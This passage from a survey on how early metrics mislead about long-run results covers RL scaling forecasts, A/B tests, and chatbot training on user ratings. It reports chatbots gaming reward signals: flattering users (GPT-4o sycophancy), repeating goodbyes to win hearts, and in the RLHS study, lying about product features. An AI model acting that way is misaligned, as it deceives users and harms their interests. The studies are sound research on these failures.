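Other early measures were less useful. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after results on separate tests had stopped improving. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, changed in almost the same way in a large-batch run and a smaller-batch run, yet the large-batch model did much better on the separate tests.

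Papers from 2026 support short extrapolations but give reasons for caution about long ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing used for the fit, but varied more in coding and planning. Both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing fitted the existing data almost perfectly. The straight line has no ceiling, so an excellent fit to the early data can't show where performance will stop improving. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* makes the same point and adds that estimating the ceiling reliably requires runs long enough to get near it.

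*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) estimated a ceiling in experiments on proving theorems. Removing up to the last 30% of the data, or a random half of it, changed the estimate by only about 1.1%, but the paper sensibly treats the estimate as a supplement to long runs rather than a replacement.

Averaging over many tasks also makes it easier to predict later performance from early results. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models as they learned from practice on 134 tasks over 12 hours. Curves fitted to an early part of the average score accurately predicted the rest for all five models, and the curves fitted better as the average included more tasks. A forecast for the average is not much help in predicting any single task, though, so a developer who cares about one skill needs to test that skill.

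### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers also use small models to decide how to train large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for choosing pre-training text. They prepared 25 versions of the text, from different sources and with different filters. On each version, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random starts per combination, for a total of 1,050 models, although they stopped many of the repeat runs early.

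They then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that gave better results in a small model also did so in the largest models. With models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, or about 240 of the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. Guessing would have been right for about 150. Training a 150-million-parameter model took about 2% of the computing needed to train the largest one.

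This is a fairly kind environment. Some datasets overtook others as the models grew, but Magnusson and colleagues conclude that this was relatively uncommon, because otherwise simple rankings could not have done so well. Noise also causes some of the errors. When the largest runs are repeated with the same data, the standard deviation of their scores can be as high as 2 percentage points, so the final ranking of two similar datasets is uncertain.

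How well small models predicted results depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted well even with 100,000 times less computing than the largest runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were no better than guessing unless they came from partly trained versions of the largest models. Magnusson and colleagues found that predictions worked best when repeated runs gave similar scores and different datasets gave very different ones.

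A more sensitive measure can make a test much more useful. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, so its accuracy is close to zero whatever data it learned from. But the probability it gives to the correct answer can still rise or fall with the quality of the data. When Magnusson and colleagues used this probability instead of accuracy, predictions for two programming tests went from little better than chance to about 80% correct. On several tests, the small models needed only 0.01% of the largest model's computing to reach that level. Using probability did not help with two mathematics tests, and accuracy tended to predict better as the small models approached full size.

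Fitting curves helped in reinforcement learning but not here. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same amount of compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. In principle, a curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another, but errors in the curve may cancel out this advantage. The comparison covered only models of up to 1 billion parameters and one ratio of text to model size, so the same rankings may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

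To keep comparisons fair, developers often train small models with identical settings on every dataset, but they would tune the settings to the chosen dataset before a full run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) showed that this mismatch makes small comparisons unreliable, since a dataset can lose only because the shared settings do not suit it. Using a lower learning rate for all the small models made the comparisons much more reliable across 23 datasets. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that short runs are a bad way to choose the learning rate itself, because the low rate is used only to compare datasets and the full run can use a different one.

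Early rankings seem more reliable for rejecting bad options than for picking the best one. *Super Apriel* (2026) compared many configurations of a single language model during training. The overall ranking was stable from early on, but the order of the top configurations could change, so the early leader did not always finish first. Keeping several good candidates is therefore less risky than keeping only the leader.

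Waiting longer to rank models does not always make the ranking a better guide to their final order. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) followed groups of image-recognition models that differed in their settings. In one group, about 91% of pairs of models were in their final order after 10 passes through the data, but only about 78% were after 50 (Kendall's τ of 0.814 and 0.551). τ then rose towards 1 near the end of training.

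### Language models that settle too early

In the experiments described so far, the learners were researchers choosing between training methods. A trained language model can also be the learner, when it makes repeated choices and sees the result of each. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of task to three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of Google models. The model saw a list of coloured buttons with unknown average payoffs and had 50 turns to earn as much as it could. Before each turn, it could read all its earlier choices and rewards.

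With 10 buttons, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried only 4 on average, while the models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters tried about 6.5. They tried almost nothing new after the first 10 turns and kept choosing the best button they had found so far. When they had to answer without first reasoning in writing, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. This is similar to the hot stove effect, except that the models often ignored options they had never tried.

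The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this error but still explored too little.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to use a standard method called UCB, which gives a bonus to options the learner has tried only a few times. In 87% of cases, the model correctly worked out which button the method favoured. But after a correct calculation, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

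Reinforcement learning on such tasks helped. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. However, exploration had fallen after the first 10,000 updates, and a researcher who stopped training then would have concluded that it made the problem worse.

Changing the reward worked better. When Schmied and colleagues added 1 point during training for each button the model had not tried before, the share it tried rose from about 50% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 70%. The simplest remedy was to make the model try every button once at the start, after which the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could use evidence about the buttons well enough, but didn't collect it on its own. Training the smallest model to imitate records of UCB's choices also brought it close to UCB's performance.

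With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB over the 50 turns. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test, because UCB spends many of its early turns trying every button and has few turns left to use what it learned. A 50-turn test can therefore make a greedy learner look better than one that would beat it over a longer period.

Gemma 2 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but more recent papers have found similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give work to. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they had picked the worse agent. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models choosing between two options rarely went back to check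 the other. Making their outputs more random changed their surface behaviour but not their underlying strategy.

A model's own account of what it is doing can also be a poor early measure. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how new or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much more of the range of options they covered. When the models had a tool that estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, all three correlations became positive.

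## User reactions as an early measure in online services and chatbots

Companies that run websites and chatbots can see within seconds how people react to a change. They can count clicks, searches and ratings from millions of users. But they usually care about results that take months to appear, such as whether people keep using the service or whether its advice helped them.

Companies often evaluate a change to a service with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the existing version (A) and others get the new one (B). Random assignment doesn't ensure that the company is measuring the right thing, or that the test lasts long enough for people to change their habits.

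### A fault that raised searches and revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The fault looked like a success because the main long-term goals of Bing's executives included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

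Users searched more because they had not found what they wanted the first time. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more useful relative to the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

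A session is a period of activity that ends when the user has done nothing for 30 minutes. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users get each version. Searches per session are ambiguous, because a rise can mean that people are struggling and a fall can mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues want searches per session to fall, as long as people still find what they are looking for. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied users come back more often, and Bing made this measure a key part of how it judged its experiments.

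Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 searches per session, for a total of 20,000 searches. A fault that raises searches per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. If users then cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17,600. A drop to about 9.1 sessions would cancel the gain, but a short test might end before users cut back.

In the Bing test, two early measures improved when the service got worse. Kohavi and colleagues inferred that users would eventually leave, which is very likely, but they did not measure this long-run loss. They also assumed that a better service attracts new users, which an A/B test can't check.

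Running a test for longer did not shrink the margin of error for several of Bing's key measures. Early trends can also be misleading. In one test, the estimated effect rose steadily for four days and seemed about to turn positive, as if users were getting used to the change. Kohavi and colleagues warn that chance often produces such trends. The estimate was the average effect so far, which can swing widely at first and then settles as data accumulate.

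### Learning to ignore advertisements

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google measured, over months, whether the advertisements people see affect their later willingness to click on others. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, while good ones make people more willing to click.

This learning is hard to measure because an increase in advertisements has two effects. It immediately changes the number of clicks, since there is more to click on, and it gradually changes people's habits. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and other changes to the site. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to separate the two effects with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

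One solution was to give both groups the same version after the test. Any remaining difference between them had to come from what they had seen during the test. But this meant waiting for the test to end, which could take several months.

To get results sooner, they added another group that received version B for only one day, and drew new users for it every day. Each day, this group saw the same version as the users who had been getting B all along. The two groups differed only in past experience, so the difference in their clicks showed how far habits had changed.

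In ten tests of changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. To see what this can do to a short test, suppose that showing more advertisements raises clicks by 10% at first, but that users' willingness to click falls by

15% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

after t days. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve matches what Google found.

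| Days since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Clicks compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10% |
| 14 | 3.1% | +6.6% |
| 60 | 9.5% | −0.4% |
| 180 | 14.3% | −5.7% |

A two-week test would favour the extra advertisements, although they reduce clicks in the long run.

Google acted on its results. In 2011 it changed its ad ranking to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. The Google case is much stronger evidence of a reversal than the Bing case, although they don't report how much revenue changed.

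Google identified users by cookies, which are small files that a website stores in a browser. People who keep the same cookies for months may not be typical users, but Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because ad quality reliably predicted how users' behaviour would change. They used this relation to forecast long-run effects without running a new study each time. The forecasts worked for many changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict.

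### How a rating becomes a training reward

Developers use ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, as well as to choose between finished versions of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic steps. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and developers score each one on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

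Users can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and do so for about one in 1,000. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict which ones users would mark. They then had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and trained it towards the one the reward model scored highest. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

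A rating can miss an answer's later consequences because the user gives it before they happen. Someone who asks a chatbot how to confront a friend may like the answer and mark it with a heart, then lose the friend the next day. The reward model is trained on the heart, with no record of the lost friendship.

Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, but the results are evidence that hearts are not a bad sign in general.

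Giving hearts a lot of weight in training caused problems, though. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on hearts, using an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

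The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Good conversations led to both goodbyes and hearts, but training rewarded goodbyes as if they caused the hearts, which is the confounding problem described earlier for medical surrogates. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds only about 28 per 100,000 answers, while answers containing "bye" rose by about 2,100 per 100,000.

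Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The A/B test measured hearts but did not track whether users came back.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

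The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Raising that share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more common.

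OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions instead of live users. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

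OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It kept user ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The case shows that users' first reactions can fail to reveal a serious fault. It doesn't establish that higher ratings led to worse long-run outcomes, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published no figures for ratings or outcomes. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the fault.

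### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether feedback is more reliable when people learn how things turned out before giving it. They simulated a shop in which a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks a chatbot about three products and then buys one or none. Only the chatbot can see all the features.

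Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer and judge which of two chatbot services was better. In one version of the experiment, the model judged them right after the conversation. In the other, it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task and used them to train chatbots.

They also calculated how much each customer really benefited. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For anyone else, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,200 scored 0.8. The results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, were as follows.

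| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. As training on immediate feedback went on, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell. The simulation measured both satisfaction and benefit, so this inversion is documented.

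An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects from the product, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. But lying doesn't change the television's resolution, so a chatbot gains less from it when the customer gives the rating after the outcome. The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate for this to work. The average benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the smaller chatbot model simulated them instead of a much larger model.

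A later rating can still come too early. Suppose that each step after the conversation is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and that γ is the discount factor. Liang and colleagues' analysis implies that a comparison of two chatbots that stops after N steps can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. So knowing the first consequence of some advice doesn't help much if most of its effects come later.

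Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, both based on the newer Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person did a shopping task with one chatbot, rated the chatbot, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice as a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
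|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Real people gave both chatbots nearly the same first ratings, so those ratings did not show which chatbot was better. Immediate ratings clearly favored the worse chatbot only in the simulation, where a language model gave the ratings. The task was also unusually simple, because people could ask only set questions and a single fact decided whether a product was suitable.

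### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Advice about relationships rarely has such a clear outcome. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on how flattering advice affects people in a conflict (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

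In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

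The table gives the estimated effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

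People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. In the experiment with 801 people, participants who were told that the reply came from a person rated it more highly, but flattery changed participants' judgment about as much whether or not they were told this.

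Ratings and willingness to repair the relationship clearly moved in opposite directions within a single session, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people later made up with each other. In the experiment with real conflicts, the chatbot took its assigned side whatever had happened, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, part of the difference could come from people's reactions to criticism.

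Flattery was common in chatbots that people were already using. Researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a forum that had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Harm that users do not notice

The same conflict seems to occur in real conversations, outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

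In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier ones too. These results make an inversion plausible but don't measure one, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and couldn't follow users afterwards. Risky conversations seemed to become more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because the people giving ratings changed.

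Asking users again later would reveal only some of the harm. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, people adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, and many acted on them. Most of these people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so they might have rated the advice highly even after it had harmed them.

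Human feedback was still central to training chatbots in early 2026, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers also used examples generated from written principles. They add that most preference data captures what people want in the short term. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention, meaning whether users come back, as a training signal.

Retention takes longer to measure than a rating, but it may have the same flaw. Bing could use return visits as a sign of quality because people notice when a search engine fails and can switch to another. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, people wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A company that trained a chatbot to bring users back could therefore end up rewarding flattery, even if it waited months for the results.

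## Methods for learning and evaluation when early scores may mislead

Waiting for the long-run outcome is the surest protection against a misleading early score, but doctors, employers and software companies often have to decide sooner. Asking for ratings after the consequences are known, as in the simulated shop, can provide better information. Other methods change what a learner experiences, forecast the late result, or allocate a limited number of long trials more carefully. Each depends on an assumption that early scores alone can't confirm.

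### Simulated experience

When people would learn the wrong lesson from a wicked environment, one way to help them is to build a kind one. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) did this with computer simulations that let people watch outcomes one at a time instead of reading a description of the odds.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%, but people often guess about 80%. In a simulation, a learner presses a button, sees a patient who has tested positive, and finds out whether that patient is ill. After 100 patients, the learner will have seen about seven who are ill and can estimate the probability from experience, without knowing the formula.

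*Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, Soyer's working-paper version of the study, describes two experiments. In the first, people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems with and without simulated experience. In the second, they used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. Even people with no statistical training gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes, and many preferred learning this way. Hogarth and colleagues add that people usually get such problems wrong. They also report that participants were confident in their answers after the simulation, and in this case the confidence was justified.

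Methods other than simulation may also work. Lee and Burns tested ways of convincing people of the solution to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle that even mathematicians get wrong. Simulated trials and a guided diagram each convinced people more than a bare statement of the answer did. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a review of health communication, covered simulated experience and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

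A simulation can show a learner in minutes results that would otherwise take years to appear. In Otto and Love's two-button task, a player who could simulate the next 11 trials would see the payoff from the long-term option rise from 10 points to 80. But the simulation's builder must already know the rule that links early choices to later payoffs. Students trained on a simulator based on the typhoid physician's own records would have learned his mistaken method of diagnosing the disease by feeling patients' tongues.

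Short simulations can also miss rare events. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* warns that personal experience is especially misleading when risks are rare, delayed and noisy. A simulation removes the delay, but someone who watches 50 outcomes still has a 61% chance of never seeing an event that has a 1% chance of occurring each time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 300 outcomes.

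### Retesting a few rejected options

When nobody knows enough to build a simulation, the direct way to learn about rejected options is to accept a few at random. The personnel manager in case C hires nobody who scores below 10, and so never learns whether the cut-off is right.

Suppose 100 applicants a year score below 10 and the company has room for more staff. An employee who does well is worth $20,000 to the company, and one who does badly costs it $10,000. The manager believes that 20% of the low scorers would do well, which means an average loss of $4,000 per hire. But if half of them would do well, the company would gain an average of $5,000 per hire, and it gives up $500,000 a year by rejecting them all.

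The manager hires ten low scorers at random to find out how many do well. Low scorers are worth hiring if more than a third of them do well, so the manager decides to drop the cut-off if at least four of the ten succeed.

| Share of low scorers who would do well | Average result of hiring ten | Chance that at least four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$40,000 | 12% |
| 50% | +$50,000 | 83% |

If the manager thinks there is a one in four chance that the second row is true, the retest costs $17,500 on average. The better-informed decision is worth about $67,000 in the following year alone, even after allowing for the chance that the manager drops the cut-off by mistake. The retest would cost more if the company had a fixed number of jobs, because each low scorer would then take the place of a high scorer.

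The manager has to choose the ten low scorers at random, because the results of the ten most impressive would be a poor guide to how the other 90 would perform. Random choice also lets the manager correct the overall statistics, because each of the ten represents ten low scorers. Suppose that 60 of 100 high scorers and two of the ten low scorers do well. The raw success rate is 62 out of 110, or 56%, but the best estimate for all 200 applicants is (60 + 20)/200, or 40%.

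The retested people also need the same treatment as everyone else. If supervisors know who got in by lottery and give them less help, the manager has replaced case C with case E. The trial must also last long enough, because an option that needs practice will fail a second short test for the same reason it failed the first.

The evidence for retesting comes mostly from the experiments on exploration described earlier. Forcing animals to try a variable food source weakened their bias against it, and making a language model try every button once brought it close to a much better strategy. These results show that forced trials can correct an underestimate of an option, but not that retesting is worthwhile in hiring, where each trial is slow and expensive. Retesting is also unacceptable where one failure would be intolerable, as it would be if an airline let a few randomly chosen pilots who had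 failed their exams fly passenger jets.

### The surrogate index

An evaluator with past records of both early and late results can try to forecast the late result of something new. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into one such forecast.

The method needs two datasets. The older one contains early measures S, background characteristics X and the long-run outcome Y. The new one is an experiment that has recorded S and X, but not yet Y. The analyst first uses the older data to predict Y from S and X. This prediction is the surrogate index:

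μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

In words, it is the average long-run outcome of people in the older data who had those early results and that background. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The forecast of the long-run effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | control].

If the prediction is a weighted sum, the forecast is the sum of each early effect times its weight. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, an extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and an extra point in reading goes with a 1-percentage-point higher chance. The forecast is 4·0.5 + 2·1, or 4 percentage points. An early measure that goes with worse outcomes in the older records gets a negative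 weight, so a gain on that measure lowers the forecast.

The forecast is correct on average under three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison.** The treated and control groups differ only by chance, or in ways that X captures. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the analyst knows S and X, knowing who received the treatment adds nothing to the forecast of Y. This is Prentice's criterion.
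- **Comparability.** People with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the older data and in the experiment.

The last two can fail together. Athey and colleagues imagine an analyst who learns from informative advertisements that clicks are often followed by purchases. The analyst then uses clicks to judge a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Also measuring the time each person spends on the seller's website would help, because clickbait visitors leave quickly. Several early measures are usually safer than one, since a treatment is less likely to bypass or inflate them all.

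### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its extra services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers tried to forecast it from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

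| Quarters of early data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, a forecast that assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%, while the index was almost exactly right. With only one quarter of data, the index was much too low. Six quarters were enough here, but the researchers could tell only because they had the nine-year result.

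They also tested the assumptions directly. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the programme affected later employment in ways the early measures missed. But comparability did not hold, as Riverside residents ended up with employment rates about 1 percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The forecast may have been accurate anyway because a gap that affects treated and control groups equally disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's employment rate from the other's.

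Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any long-run effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The forecast's accuracy therefore came largely from that assumption, and a narrow margin of error around such a forecast indicates its precision only if the assumption holds. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine how the conclusion changes as surrogacy weakens.

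### Does the index work elsewhere?

A single success in job training is weak evidence about other fields. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the index's forecasts with actual results in nine long trials in development economics. The index tended to underestimate positive long-run effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An error in a consistent direction is less of a problem than an unpredictable one, but it could still lead a government to drop a programme with a small real benefit.

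*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to forecast revenue from customers over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. A policy for targeting customers that was designed around revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

The broadest recent evidence comes from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants did not consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast of the long-run effect, the short-run effect on the same measure. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix. According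 to Sigerson and colleagues, decisions at two weeks would have matched decisions at two months in 95% of those tests.

This seems to contradict the job-training result because the two groups judged forecasts differently. Companies mostly ask whether an early result leads to the right decision. By that standard, an estimate of 11.7 points when the true value is 6.4 is a success, because the decision would favour the programme either way. The same estimate would be a failure for a government comparing the programme's benefits with its costs.

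The workshop also identified reversals, mainly in changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality rules, the most important of which limited clickbait, from the ranking of posts. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. In another Facebook test, people who received only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the service at first, but more after a year.

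These cases don't show how often reversals occur. Sigerson and colleagues think published work exaggerates their frequency, because reversals make interesting papers. But as in case C, companies also stop most changes that look bad early on, so they rarely find out whether an early loser would have recovered. Keeping a few randomly chosen early losers running would help show how often they recover.

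### Learning from past experiments

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. They propose predicting later effects from earlier ones instead of predicting each person's outcome. For a new experiment, their method finds past experiments whose daily effects followed a similar path in the first 20 days and uses them to forecast the effect on day 55.

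They tested this in chronological order, using only earlier experiments to forecast the next 50. The method was substantially more accurate than two others that used the average outcomes in each experiment's treatment and control groups to predict outcome levels. They did not compare it with a full surrogate index built from individual users' records. The method needs a large stock of finished long experiments, which few organisations have, and it is of little use for a kind of change that nobody has tried.

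Past experiments can also mislead by chance. If the users who happen to get version B are unusually keen, they will be more active both in the first week and six months later. Early and late effects will then appear to move together even if the changes did nothing. Suppose that true early effects have a variance of 1, and that each extra point of true early effect lowers the late effect by 0.2. Suppose that the luck of the draw also adds errors with a variance of 1 to the early effects, and that each point of luck raises the late figure by 0.8. An analyst who plots late effects against early ones will find a slope of

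(−0.2·1 + 0.8·1)/(1 + 1) = +0.3.

A better early result predicts a worse late one, but past data seem to show that the early measure is a good guide. As one remedy, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's users into two random halves and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The halves share the same true effects but not the same random errors, so with enough experiments the analyst can recover the true slope of −0.2.

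### Successive halving

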